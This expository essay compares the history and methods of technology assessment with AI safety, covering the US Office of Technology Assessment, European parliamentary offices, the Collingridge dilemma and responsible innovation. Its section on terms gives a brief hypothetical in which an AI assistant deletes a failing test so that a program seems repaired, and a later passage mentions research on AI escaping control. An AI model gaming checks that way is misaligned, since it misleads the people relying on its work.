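# Why AI safety developed largely apart from the technology assessment tradition

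## What are technology assessment and AI safety, and in what sense are they separate?

Technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's likely effects on society, done to inform public decisions about it. Much of it serves parliaments. As an institution, it dates from 1972, when the US Congress voted to create its own Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). AI safety, which began around 2000, is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing severe harm, including harm from systems that act against human intentions. People in both fields try to work out what a technology may do while there is still time to change course, but the two fields have had little contact for most of the time both have existed.

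### The terms

In *The Technology Assessment Act of 1972*, the US Congress told OTA to give "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology, so an assessor studies benefits as well as harms. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency that now does this work for Congress, uses a broader definition in its *Technology Assessment Design Handbook* (2021), which includes indirect and delayed effects on society, the environment and the economy. When a GAO team assessed climate engineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, it read the literature, interviewed scientists and officials, surveyed public opinion, held an expert meeting and graded how close each technique was to practical use.

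European assessors treat debate as part of what technology assessment produces, whereas in the American definitions the product is information. *What is Technology Assessment?*, by EPTA, the network of European parliamentary offices, describes a process that is "scientific, interactive and communicative" and that helps the public and politicians form opinions.

Much technology assessment draws on science and technology studies (STS), the social science of how people make and use science and technology. An STS scholar might study how science fiction shapes the futures that engineers imagine for AI. People in STS tend to stress that no technology had to develop the way it did.

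Definitions of AI safety differ in breadth. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call a system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious use or malfunction. Typical safety work includes testing, before a model is released, whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, defines the field more narrowly, around existential risk from AI. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic review of mostly peer-reviewed research, objects to that narrower definition because engineers had already spent decades making AI systems robust and reliable. The broad definition fits the field today, but the narrow one is closer to what a technology assessor would have met ten or fifteen years ago. The isolation of that narrower field most needs explaining, since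 it set out to foresee what a technology would do to the whole of society.

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An AI system permanently taking control of the world would be an example, but a pandemic that killed millions and left societies able to recover would not. The second half of the definition is a problem because someone has to judge which prospects are worth having. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of the study of such risks, argues that a definition based on lost value ties the field to one group's values.

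Alignment, in its simplest sense, means getting a system to pursue what its makers intend. If a programmer asks an AI assistant to repair a program and the assistant deletes the test that exposes the fault, the assistant is misaligned in a small way. Bengio and colleagues use the word more loosely, so that the intentions or values may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. Deciding whose should count is a political matter of the kind technology assessors are used to handling.

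AI ethics is research on the fairness, accountability and social effects of AI systems, mostly those already in use. A standard example is checking whether a face-recognition program makes more mistakes with dark-skinned people than with light-skinned ones.

### One question put to both

Suppose a company has trained a new general-purpose model, which can write, program and answer questions on most subjects. Should the company release it?

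A safety researcher starts with the model and asks what severe harm it could do, either through misuse or by its own actions. The methods Bengio and colleagues describe include red-teaming, in which people look for ways to make the model misbehave, and uplift studies. An uplift study measures what the model adds by comparing people who attempt a task with it to people who attempt the same task with, say, only an internet connection. The researcher then compares the results with thresholds the company set in advance, each tied to a promise to take a particular precaution if the model reaches it. The researcher also consults the company's engineers, specialists in biology or computer security, and perhaps outside testers.

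An AI safety assessment may end with a safety case, which is a structured argument, typically from the developer, that the system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Managers or regulators use it to decide whether to release the system. In 2025, several companies could not rule out through testing that their new models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons, so they added safeguards before releasing them.

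A technology assessor would first widen the question. Under GAO's procedure, the team begins with a situation analysis, which covers how mature the technology is, what legal, economic and political conditions surround it, and who has a stake in it. The team decides what to study only after this analysis. It might ask who would use such models and for what, whose work would change, and which effects would show up late. It might also ask whether something else would serve the same purpose, since Congress made identifying alternatives one of OTA's duties. The team would consult government agencies, academics, companies, nonprofit groups and others whom the technology may affect. Participatory versions of the method also involve ordinary citizens.

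An assessment produces a report to the legislature, often with policy options. GAO tells its teams to set out the opportunities and drawbacks of each option without giving a single overall ranking or endorsing any of them. The assessor would therefore never tell the company whether to release its model. When GAO studied AI tools for patient care, it asked which policies could increase the benefits and reduce the difficulties of such tools in general.

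So both documents could be sound and still not overlap. The safety case might not cover the jobs that the model would change, and the assessment might appear months after the release, written by people who had never tested the model. Congress, for example, barred OTA from running its own laboratories or test facilities.

The contrast is weaker at the level of governments. The *International AI Safety Report* looks much like a technology assessment. Governments asked for it, more than 100 experts contributed, and it summarises evidence without recommending policies. Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench bad rules and acting late may leave people exposed. This closely resembles what technology assessors call the Collingridge dilemma, that a technology is easiest to change when its effects are still unknown. But the 2026 edition moved away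 from the breadth of an assessment, dropping the 2025 edition's coverage of bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, though it kept chapters on labour markets and human autonomy.

### The two histories side by side

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford was home to much early work on AI risk, and the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS) in Karlsruhe is one of the main centres of technology assessment. In 2014 an FHI researcher made a call to learn about technology assessment. *A conversation with Miles Brundage* (Beckstead, 2014) is the write-up of that call. Ten years later ITAS took up AI risk in a project, *Uncontrollable artificial intelligence*, on whether AI could escape human control. *AI going rogue?*, a review from ITAS by Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, examines the unstated assumptions behind such fears in 81 papers. Parliamentary assessors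 also study advanced AI. EPTA's list of its members' new work includes a German project on the potential and risks of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision.

| Date | Technology assessment | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Congress passes the Technology Assessment Act, which establishes OTA | |
| 1995 | Congress ends OTA's funding | |
| 2002 | GAO begins assessments for Congress; the function becomes permanent in 2008 | |
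| 2005 | | FHI opens in Oxford |
| 2014 | Brundage, a doctoral student in responsible innovation, explains the field to FHI | Beckstead, of FHI, asks what the field could offer on catastrophic risk |
| 2019 | GAO forms a dedicated science and technology team and issues the first edition of its handbook | |
| 2023 | | Governments at the Bletchley Park summit initiate an international scientific report on AI |
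| 2024 | ITAS starts its project on uncontrollable AI | FHI closes |
| January 2025 | | The first *International AI Safety Report* appears |
| February 2026 | | Bengio and colleagues publish the second, with a narrower scope |

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), the best-known American assessment office, closed ten years before the opening of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the best-known early institute for AI risk.

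### What "apart" can mean

Two fields can be separate in their people, citations, methods, funders or institutions, and they can be linked in one of these ways without being linked in any of the others.

In 2014, Nick Beckstead called Miles Brundage, then at Arizona State University, because a colleague at FHI had recommended him as someone who knew both fields. Brundage worked on responsible innovation, a framework that asks researchers and funders to anticipate effects, reflect on their aims, include others and respond to what they learn. He had also read most of FHI's work on the future of AI and attended a workshop there. According to Beckstead's notes, Brundage guessed that most people in his area had either never heard of FHI or lumped it together with futurists in general. This was one student's impression, and he warned that he did not know all the neighbouring disciplines well, though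 he was better placed than most to judge.

The same notes record differences of method that more contact between the two groups would not have removed. FHI often looked twenty or more years ahead, studied the dangers of particular future technologies and worried about the worst case. People in responsible innovation and technology assessment looked less far ahead and focused on institutions that could cope with many possible futures, and much of technology assessment dealt with middling cases. An assessor who thinks nobody can usefully study the world of 2035 would not start studying it just because they knew safety researchers.

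The two fields also drew on different people. According to Beckstead, social scientists and humanists did much of the work in technology assessment. According to Tech Policy Press, in *The AI Safety community exists but its impact is uncertain*, many people in AI safety came to it through effective altruism. That movement took shape at Oxford, began as an attempt to make philanthropy rational, and later turned to threats to humanity's survival.

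Technology assessment and AI safety also have different funders. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) puts the AI safety grants of one charitable funder, Open Philanthropy, at $336 million, and mentions further grants from OpenAI for work on the safety of superhuman systems. Legislatures and ministries pay for most of the technology assessment described here. Congress authorised up to $5 million for OTA's first two fiscal years, and Germany's research ministry funded the ITAS project. The dollar figures are half a century apart, so comparing them is of little use. The source of the money matters more, because a parliament's assessors have to stay useful to members of every party, while a charitable funder can back a single idea about the future for years.

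Citations are easier to count than most of these links. A safety researcher who writes about release decisions without citing any earlier assessment of a comparable technology is working separately from technology assessment in this sense, even if they once worked for a parliament.

Since the links vary independently, separation is a matter of degree. In the Karlsruhe project, for example, ITAS chose a central topic of AI safety and set out to weigh the arguments, as a safety researcher would. It also planned to study the stories and visions that give the fear its meaning, as technology assessors tend to do. The project took its subject from AI safety, but its funding and much of its method came from elsewhere.

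### A different quarrel

Readers who have heard of a split over AI risk probably know the public dispute between AI safety and AI ethics, which is separate from the split between AI safety and technology assessment. Häggström, who leans to the safety side, traces that dispute mainly to competition for attention and money. Some AI ethicists complain that talk of extinction crowds out the harms of systems already in use, but Häggström cites two findings that cast doubt on this. In a preliminary study, attention to AI ethics rose during 2023, after two widely reported open letters about extreme risks. In an experiment, people who first read about AI safety concerns gave more support to work on AI ethics.

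Technology assessment belongs to neither side of the dispute between AI safety and AI ethics. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 3,550 papers from those two fields, taking its AI ethics papers from two conferences founded in 2018. By then technology assessment had existed for 46 years and had covered energy, genetically modified crops and many other subjects besides AI. Like AI ethics, it is concerned with who gains and who loses, and like AI safety, it looks ahead, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found to be more typical of safety papers than of ethics papers.

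Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways in which AI ethics and AI safety can deal with their tensions: attack, disengagement, polite coexistence and serious attempts to find common problems. None of these quite describes the relationship between technology assessment and AI safety in 2014. Even disengagement, as they define it, is a deliberate refusal to take up the other side's ideas, so it doesn't apply to people who had not heard of those ideas. According to Brundage, as recorded in Beckstead's notes, those who did know of apocalyptic predictions about AI routinely treated them as beliefs for social scientists to explain rather than as risks to assess.

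## How do parliaments assess a technology?

The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) set the pattern that other parliaments copied or deliberately changed. OTA began work in 1974 with a budget of $2 million and a staff of 42. By 1993 it had about 210 people, and its budget peaked at $21.3 million in 1995, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020). It produced about 750 publications in all, including workshop proceedings and short background papers as well as full assessments.

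### From request to report

A full assessment by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) took one to two years and cost about $500,000 before overheads, according to *The OTA Legacy*, the archive the office issued when it closed. The office's study of missile defence is a good example to follow step by step, because so many people cared what it concluded.

In March 1983 President Reagan called on American scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The Pentagon responded with the Strategic Defense Initiative, soon known as Star Wars, a research programme on lasers, particle beams and other weapons that might shoot down Soviet missiles in flight. The Pentagon planned to spend about $33 billion on the programme in its first six years, and most of the weapons existed only as designs.

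OTA's analysts could not start a study on their own. A study needed a request from a committee chair, from OTA's governing board, or from its director in consultation with the board. In practice the chair and the senior member of the other party usually asked together. The requests to study missile defence came from the House Armed Services Committee and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. OTA's staff also sought out requests. *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment* (Warner, 1984), a hostile account written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, cites a Senate aide who described them as continually "lobbying" legislators to ask for studies.

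The board that had to approve them had six senators and six representatives, with each chamber's seats split evenly between the two parties. It ordered the study on 22 March 1984. According to Warner, board meetings averaged less than an hour because OTA staff and the members' aides had usually settled any difficulties beforehand.

A team of seven analysts then did the work, with help from contractors. They held a workshop on Soviet military doctrine, and in September 1984 OTA staff went to the CIA for a two-hour briefing on Soviet missile defences. The CIA's memo on the meeting, *Request from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)*, shows that the briefers also covered gaps in American intelligence.

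Meanwhile OTA had assembled an advisory panel of 21 people. It included Ashton Carter, a physicist who had just written a very sceptical paper on the subject and who much later became defence secretary, and Frederick Seitz, who had co-signed a letter attacking that paper. Also on the panel were a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, scientists from the nuclear weapons laboratories, and managers from Lockheed, Rockwell and Martin Marietta. Warner still thought the panel was lopsided, estimating that it had about four opponents of Star Wars for every sympathiser.

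Panels like this met two or three times to suggest lines of inquiry and criticise drafts. Nobody tried to make them agree. Peter Blair, an OTA assistant director, explained in a 1994 talk that if consensus had been possible, Congress probably wouldn't have asked for the study.

OTA also sent drafts to outside reviewers, sometimes as many as a hundred. The project team decided which criticisms to accept, and a memo to the director and the board set out the main criticisms and OTA's replies. The board's final vote was on the procedure, that is, whether OTA had consulted everyone with a stake and taken the review seriously. Blair told of a board member who voted to release a study of the textile industry and the next day put out a press release attacking some of its policy options. Blair saw no hypocrisy in this, since the member had certified the process and then spoken up for his constituents.

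The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)'s *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985) laid out five possible research programmes. One was the administration's own. Two aimed to deploy weapons sooner, with existing or near-term technology. The other two would have slowed the work and cut its budget, and one of them kept older nuclear-armed interceptors ready as a hedge. OTA worked out what each programme would mean for the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences and for arms talks with the Soviet Union, but did not say which one Congress should choose.

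OTA was much less reserved on questions of fact. It found that ensuring the survival of the American population appeared impossible if the Soviets were determined to prevent it. It also said nobody could yet estimate the cost of a working system, since no official design existed. To show the scale of the task, OTA made up its own design, with five levels of increasing capability.

The rule against recommendations goes back to the fight over creating the Office of Technology Assessment. At the hearings, the economist Larry Ruff argued that societies are too complex for any committee to trace a technology's effects, even past ones. Critics in industry called the idea "technology harassment", and some members of Congress feared that the office would make policy for them. In a 1995 article, the historian Gregory Kunkle shows that supporters responded by promising that the office would only supply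 information.

### The paper the Pentagon wanted withdrawn

Carter's sceptical paper had gone through far fewer of these steps. OTA hired him in 1983, expecting Congress would soon want to know about space weapons, and two senators then asked for the result. In *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, Carter (1984) judged a perfect or near-perfect defence so unlikely that neither the public nor the government should count on one.

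He judged weapons that nobody had built by relying on general properties that were unlikely to change, whichever design was chosen. A missile is easiest to destroy while its engines are burning, because it is then one large, hot target. Later it releases several warheads, perhaps among many decoys. The engines of the American MX missile burned for about three minutes. But studies done for the Pentagon had found that a missile of about the same size, carrying a quarter less payload, could finish burning in under one minute, low enough for the atmosphere to shield it from some of the proposed beams. The Soviets could therefore take away most of the time the defender had to hit a burning missile by giving up some payload.

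This was a background paper, so the board did not have to approve it. It cost $29,700, and the director could spend up to $30,000 without the board's approval. In June 1984 the Deputy Secretary of Defense asked OTA to withdraw the paper, and the Pentagon complained of "numerous errors" and "false conclusions". OTA's director, John Gibbons, gave the paper and the Pentagon's criticisms to three outside reviewers, including a retired Air Force general and a former Pentagon under secretary. All three told him not to withdraw it. Warner dismisses the reviewers as opponents of missile defence, but offers evidence for only one.

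There was a second charge, that the paper gave away defence secrets. According to Kunkle, it did not hold up.

The full assessment, with Seitz on its panel, took longer than Carter's paper but reached much the same view of a perfect defence. OTA noted that the administration by then appeared to agree. The assessment also gave Congress the research options and their consequences, which Carter's paper had not tried to supply.

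### Factories, offices and a computer that had to work first time

OTA took up automation in the early 1980s, publishing the results of a workshop on the social effects of robots in 1982. In a full assessment, *Computerized Manufacturing Automation* (1984), it expected robots and computer-aided design to have little effect on national unemployment that decade, but foresaw trouble in regions that depended on metalworking. *Information Technology R&D* (1985) included a case study of AI research, and *The Electronic Supervisor* (1987) covered employers' use of computers to count keystrokes and time phone calls. Most of this work concerned machines already in use or close to it, and the people who would have to work alongside them.

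The missile defence studies came closer to what would later worry AI safety researchers. Within minutes, computers would have to track thousands, possibly hundreds of thousands, of objects, tell warheads from decoys, and assign a weapon to each target. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out in 1985 that nobody could ever fully test such a system under operational conditions. It added that most analysts thought writing the software would be a monumental task.

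In 1988, after almost two more years of study, OTA concluded that the "Star Wars" missile defense system would probably "suffer a catastrophic failure" the first time the country needed it (Los Angeles Times, *Panel Says ‘Star Wars’ Wouldn’t Work*). AI safety researchers face a similar problem with systems whose worst failures might appear only in real use. OTA identified this problem through ordinary software engineering, without supposing that the machine might have aims of its own.

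### Why Congress closed the office

Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994 on a promise to shrink the government. The following year they ended funding for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), except for $3.6 million to shut it down, and the office closed on 29 September 1995.

One explanation is partisan. Some Republicans had long thought the office wasteful and biased against them, and the Star Wars dispute had given them a grievance. In 1984 Ted Stevens, a Republican senator on OTA's own board, warned that by taking up such partisan subjects Gibbons might be "setting the stage for the destruction" of the office. After the 1994 election, Senate Republican leaders argued that the Congressional Research Service, which already answered members' questions, could take over much of OTA's work.

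The other explanation is that too few members had any use for OTA. An ordinary member could ask for a briefing or a background paper, but only a committee could commission a full assessment. Critics complained, according to the Congressional Research Service, that OTA served a narrow constituency in Congress and that its reports were too slow for the pace of legislation. The House did not appoint its half of the board in OTA's last year.

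The election explains when Congress closed OTA but not why it chose OTA, since the same budget-cutters kept the Congressional Research Service and GAO open. Partisan anger alone was not enough either. OTA had survived the Star Wars quarrel when Republicans held both the White House and the Senate, and it had Republican supporters such as Representative Amo Houghton, who mourned it in the Congressional Record. OTA's lack of users therefore seems the better explanation of why it was so easy to close.

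Kunkle, writing while OTA was still open, saw that its caution had left it with two bad options. If it claimed a bolder role, the new majority would close it. If it called itself a neutral source of information, members could reply that they already had one. Congress never repealed the 1972 Act, so OTA still exists in law, and members have since introduced several bills to restore its funding.

### How Europe varied the model

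By the time OTA closed, several European parliaments had offices of their own. None was a straight copy.

| Office | Started | Who does the assessing | Usual product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary Office for Scientific and Technological Assessment (OPECST), France | 1983 | Members of both chambers, who hold the hearings themselves | Reports with recommendations |
| Rathenau Institute, Netherlands (called NOTA until 1994) | 1986 | Its own researchers | Reports for parliament and for public debate |
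| Science and Technology Options Assessment (STOA), European Parliament | 1987 | Outside researchers under contract, overseen by a panel of members | Studies, often with policy options |
| Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), United Kingdom | 1989 | A small staff of advisers, helped by visiting doctoral students | Briefings of about four pages |
| Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB) | 1990 | A research institute in Karlsruhe, today's ITAS, under contract | Long reports with options |

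These arrangements deal with OTA's difficulties in different ways. The French put politicians in charge of the study, so a report has the support of at least one or two members from the start, and those members can recommend whatever they like. The British chose speed over depth and wrote for every member instead of a few committees. In Germany the analysts belong to a research institute that would survive if parliament cancelled the contract. The Dutch institute can choose its own subjects and addresses the public as well as parliament. The European offices formed their network, EPTA, in 1990.

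Denmark departed furthest from the American model. The Danish Board of Technology, which parliament had set up in the mid-1980s, held its first consensus conference in 1987, on genetic engineering in industry and agriculture. For such a conference, the organisers recruit about fifteen citizens with no professional stake in the subject. Over two weekends the citizens read briefing material, decide what they want to know and help to choose the experts. They question the experts at a public meeting lasting three or four days, then withdraw to write a verdict they can all agree on. The experts may correct only errors of fact. The citizens read the verdict aloud, and the organisers send it to parliament.

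OTA put experts and interested parties on its panels, did not ask them to agree, and had its staff write the report. The Danish method is better suited to finding out what people would accept once they understood a technology. But fifteen people cannot represent a country, and whoever prepares their briefing material has a good deal of influence over them. Parliament is also free to ignore the result, though in 1987 it left the genetic engineering of animals out of its new biotechnology research programme after the citizens objected to it. Danish politicians ended the Board's public funding in 2011, as American politicians had ended OTA's, and the Board carried on as a private foundation.

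### What this kind of assessment does well, and where it breaks

Parliamentary assessment works best when a technology is contested and the legislature has to vote on it. The missile defence study gave both sides a common description of the problem, including points they already agreed on, such as the need for some research. It also shows that assessors could handle a technology that did not exist yet, although in this case a president had just staked billions of dollars on it and two committees wanted to know whether to pay for it.

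Without such a client, OTA had trouble starting anything. Emilio Daddario, the congressman who did most to create it, had wanted an early-warning system, but once it opened, the board wanted answers to questions that members already had. The board's chairman, Senator Edward Kennedy, proposed the first study, on generic drugs, and the board approved it without waiting for OTA's council of outside advisers. The head of the council resigned in 1975. When OTA's second director, Russell Peterson, drew up his own list of priority subjects, the board resented it, and he lasted little more than a year. Kunkle concludes that OTA became a service that gave advice on demand. An office run that way is unlikely to investigate a remote danger that no committee chair has asked about.

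Assessments are slow partly because panels, workshops and a hundred reviewers take time, and Congress often votes before they are finished. OTA sometimes dealt with this by delivering a large study in pieces, as it did during the energy crisis of the 1970s. In December 1994 Robert Walker, the incoming Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, demanded shorter studies as a condition of OTA's survival. Kunkle thought that shortening them would remove the last reason for having a separate office. POST's short briefings avoid the delay, but four pages leave little room for original analysis.

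Assessors also depend on other people for information. OTA had quite strong legal powers to obtain it. Federal agencies had to supply what it asked for, and its board could issue subpoenas by majority vote. But the subpoena power belonged to the politicians on the board, who were evenly split between the parties, so neither party could use it without at least one vote from the other. The law also did not guarantee access in practice. OTA recorded in a footnote that, while it was studying missile defence, the executive branch refused to let Congress see a government report on the subject. French members of parliament working on a study may demand documents from bodies that depend on the state, while POST in Britain has to rely on people's willingness to talk.

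## How do constructive technology assessment and responsible innovation try to steer research?

Parliamentary assessors advise politicians, so their work affects engineers only if the politicians change a law or a budget. In the 1980s some assessors began trying to reach engineers directly, while the engineers were still making their choices. Most of these efforts start from the Collingridge dilemma, which the British scholar David Collingridge set out in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*.

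### Collingridge's dilemma and his answer

A technology is easiest to change before anyone knows its harms. Once they are obvious, Collingridge wrote, "control has become costly and slow". One of his examples was the car. In its early years, a British royal commission thought its worst problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads. By the time people worried about exhaust fumes and congestion, whole towns depended on the car.

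Collingridge's response to this dilemma was to advise people to choose technologies they could still correct after discovering a mistake. He did not think better forecasting would solve it. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, describe the tests he proposed, including how long it would take to discover an error and the "control cost", the cost of correcting it. If nobody could estimate that cost beforehand, he preferred the option with low fixed costs, because abandoning it would waste less money.

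He thought four features should worry a planner: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Nuclear power has all four. He also applied these tests to system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. A country with many small power plants gives up some economies of scale, but it can reverse a decision about one plant without risking its whole supply.

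Forecasts can even make a rigid system look necessary. Energy planners who fear shortages assume, just in case, that demand will grow quickly, and they build large power stations to meet it. Consumers get used to the plentiful supply and use more, so the forecast comes true. Collingridge called this the hedging circle.

Collingridge's most demanding conclusion was that societies should avoid decisions they cannot take in small steps. This advice is useful when a smaller alternative exists, but harder to follow when rival companies or countries are pursuing the same technology. Collingridge himself listed competition among the things that narrow people's options and weaken their criticism. Genus and Stirling point out that he wanted people usually left out of such decisions to have a say, but never explained how to identify them or how they could counter more powerful interests.

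Later approaches have concentrated on who should take part, and when.

| Approach | Who does the work | When | What can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive technology assessment (Netherlands, 1980s) | Designers, together with users, critics and regulators | Throughout the design | The product or plan |
| Real-time technology assessment (United States, 2002) | Social scientists working with laboratories | During the research | The questions researchers ask and the uses they pursue |
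| Anticipatory governance (United States, 2000s) | Universities, public agencies and citizens | Before a technology has settled into use | How well a society can respond |
| Responsible innovation (Britain and the European Union, around 2011) | Research funders and the scientists they pay | From the funding decision onwards | Whether a project goes ahead, and on what terms |

### Bringing users into the design

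Constructive technology assessment developed around NOTA (later the Rathenau Institute), which the Dutch government founded after calling for an alternative to expert forecasts of impacts. *The past and future of constructive technology assessment* (Schot and Rip, 1997) describes it as a shift from assessing a technology's effects to broadening its design process.

Designers usually perfect a product before asking the public about it. Carmakers, for example, invite drivers to try the latest model and fill in a questionnaire about comfort, speed and acceleration. The drivers ask for more of all three, and nobody finds out whether they would rather travel some other way. Schot (2001), in *Towards New Forms of Participatory Technology Development*, argues that developers should meet users, affected citizens and regulators much earlier, and keep meeting them as the design changes. Often someone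 else has to organise the meetings, because none of the parties would do so alone.

Constructive technology assessment requires designers to take part in the discussions. In 1995, residents of Groningen held four workshops on the city's traffic jams and came up with several workable traffic systems. But the traffic engineers did not attend, and in Schot's view their absence defeated the purpose.

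Schot and Rip identify three broader strategies. Technology forcing means setting a demand that existing products cannot meet, such as a very low limit on emissions, so makers have to invent something that can. In strategic niche management, a sponsor temporarily shelters a new technology from the market so its makers and users can learn from trying it. The third strategy is to create regular places, which they call loci for alignment, where developers and other groups can adjust to one another.

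Schot judges constructive technology assessment by whether participants anticipate social effects, see technical and social choices as connected, and learn. He distinguishes learning how to satisfy people's existing wants from learning to question those wants, and the second kind is rarer. The process does not commit participants to a particular result, such as less pollution.

A Dutch government programme on sustainable technology, begun in 1993, tested constructive technology assessment. One of its projects looked for protein foods that could replace meat. Companies including Unilever met three times with supermarkets, universities, consumer groups, environmental organisations and ministries. They agreed on minimum standards for a meat substitute. The developers also learned that they had paid too little attention to taste and texture, and they redirected some of their research. Several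 of the companies and universities then started new research programmes.

The process therefore changed what researchers worked on, although the participants never discussed what people value in food. Users and citizens took no part in most of the programme's other projects. The managers needed concrete technical ideas that would attract businesses, because only businesses could offer lasting funding.

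A larger experiment began in 1996, when the Dutch cabinet opened a year of public debate on whether Rotterdam needed a new harbour area. Estimates of the extra land required ranged from nothing to 2,000 hectares. The organisers reported general agreement on a shortage of about 1,000 hectares by 2018, but the participating non-governmental organisations disagreed, saying that harbour companies were wasting land because expanding was cheaper than cleaning up polluted sites.

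The government decided to build. It also agreed to study some consequences in more detail and to see whether some polluting activities could move elsewhere. Schot believes neither would have happened without the debate. Of the participants who answered a survey, 71 per cent said citizens had little influence on the outcome. Many senior officials and industry representatives had held back their comments until the open discussions were over.

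Schot helped to develop constructive assessment, so he views it sympathetically, and nobody ran the same projects without it for comparison. But he acknowledges that the results were fragile. An earlier NOTA project had persuaded firms to consider the environment when designing products, but it came to focus on small changes that were easy to adopt. NOTA had recommended that every technology subsidy programme spend at least 1 per cent of its money on assessment from the start. Then evaluators told NOTA in 1992 to concentrate on parliament and public debate, and constructive assessment lost much of its institutional support.

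### Social scientists beside the laboratory

American researchers extended the idea from the design of products to the research behind them. In *Real-time technology assessment*, Guston and Sarewitz (2002) complained that parliamentary offices usually waited for a political trigger and worked in isolation from the laboratories. They proposed that social scientists work alongside natural scientists from the start.

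They chose nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms, as their example. Suppose a laboratory is designing tiny crystals with pores that trap air pollutants. Someone might one day release them into dirty air, where people would breathe them in. Under the proposal, the assessors would do four things at the same time:

- study comparable cases from the past, such as the different public reactions to genetic modification in medicine and in farming;
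- map which laboratories are doing what;
- use surveys and media analysis to follow what people know about the crystals and fear from them;
- bring researchers and members of the public together to work through possible futures.

The research might change in the last step. The assessors and the laboratory first write a scenario of what the crystals could lead to. Members of the public and the researchers then revise it together. Back in the laboratory, the researchers may pick a different question or a different use for the crystals, and everyone records what they decided. The assessors can then check whether the research has moved away from the original scenario. Unlike constructive assessment, real-time assessment doesn't experiment with the technology itself, and it relies more on history and opinion research.

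In the 2001 budget year, the US government was spending more than $400 million on nanotechnology and promising sweeping benefits, while the computer entrepreneur Bill Joy warned of disaster from machines that could copy themselves. Guston and Sarewitz thought society could prepare without deciding which prediction was right. They pointed out that building codes and emergency plans reduce hurricane damage even though nobody can predict a particular hurricane far in advance.

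The comparison with hurricanes is less reassuring than it looks, because engineers can base a building code on the many hurricanes they have seen. A society preparing for a technology that has never existed needs some view of what is likely before it can decide which dangers deserve preparation. Whether ethicists should spend time on merely possible technologies later became a separate dispute.

Guston and Sarewitz also expected practical problems. Nanotechnology was already too big for one assessment to cover, and people seldom take an interest in a technology before they can buy it. They suggested starting with pilot projects that resembled existing public controversies.

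Anticipatory governance applies the same thinking to a whole society. Guston (2014), in *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'*, defines it as a widely shared capacity to manage new technologies "while such management is still possible". It combines foresight (exploring several plausible futures), engagement (involving the public), and integration (getting natural and social scientists to work together). This work is spread across institutions. For example, a university might train the researchers, a museum might host a public debate, and a regulator might use the results years later. Guston claims only that these activities can push technology in a more humane direction, not that they are a complete solution.

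### The nanotechnology law of 2003

The money for trying this out came from the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act*, which President George W. Bush signed in December 2003. The law set up a national research programme and required it to address ethical, legal, environmental and other social concerns as the research went on. The programme was to study those concerns, preferably in work integrated with the laboratory research, and to hold public discussions through methods such as citizens' panels and consensus conferences.

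Among other concerns, the law required the programme to consider the use of nanotechnology in developing "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity" (U.S. Code, 2018). It also called for a study of whether nanotechnology needed guidelines for responsible development, on subjects including self-replicating machines, encryption and artificial intelligence. So by 2003 Congress had put superhuman AI on the agenda of publicly funded social research, though only as a possible product of nanotechnology.

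In 2005 the National Science Foundation, the main US funder of basic science, set up two university centres for this work. It gave about $6 million over five years to Arizona State University, where Guston ran the centre, and about $5 million to the University of California, Santa Barbara. The Arizona centre put real-time assessment into practice. In 2008 it helped organise a citizens' forum, held at six places around the country, on using technology to enhance human abilities. The Santa Barbara centre studied the history of nanotechnology, the worldwide nanotechnology industry and how people perceived the technology's risks.

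The arrangement gave social scientists several years of steady funding and a reason to be in the laboratories. Their budgets were tiny compared with that of the programme they were studying, and they could not stop an experiment. Congress also did not keep renewing the law's funding authorisations for the agencies. These ran only to 2008, though many of the law's other provisions have no end date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*.

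Some evidence of change came from inside laboratories. Before joining the Arizona group, Erik Fisher spent long periods in an engineering laboratory at the University of Colorado, asking researchers what they were deciding and what else they might do. He reported that these conversations led some of them to alter their experiments or safety practices. The researchers could make these changes themselves, so the changes do not show whether a social scientist could have persuaded the laboratory to give up a line of research or its funder to choose another field.

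### Responsible innovation

Responsible innovation gave funders a larger role. René von Schomberg, a European Commission official, described it in 2011 as a process in which innovators and other members of society answer to one another, with the aim of making innovations ethically acceptable, sustainable and socially desirable. On this view, a funder should ask not only whether an innovation is safe but also whether society needs it.

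In a 2013 article, Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten set out four dimensions of responsible innovation: anticipation, reflexivity (examining one's own assumptions and motives), inclusion and responsiveness. They describe responsiveness, as quoted by Genus and Stirling, as a "capacity to change shape or direction" as values and circumstances change.

Responsiveness is the hardest of the four to fake. A funder can commission scenarios, hold workshops and publish everybody's reflections without changing the project. To be responsive, it has to be willing to delay, alter or stop funding the project.

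### A hose, a balloon and five criteria

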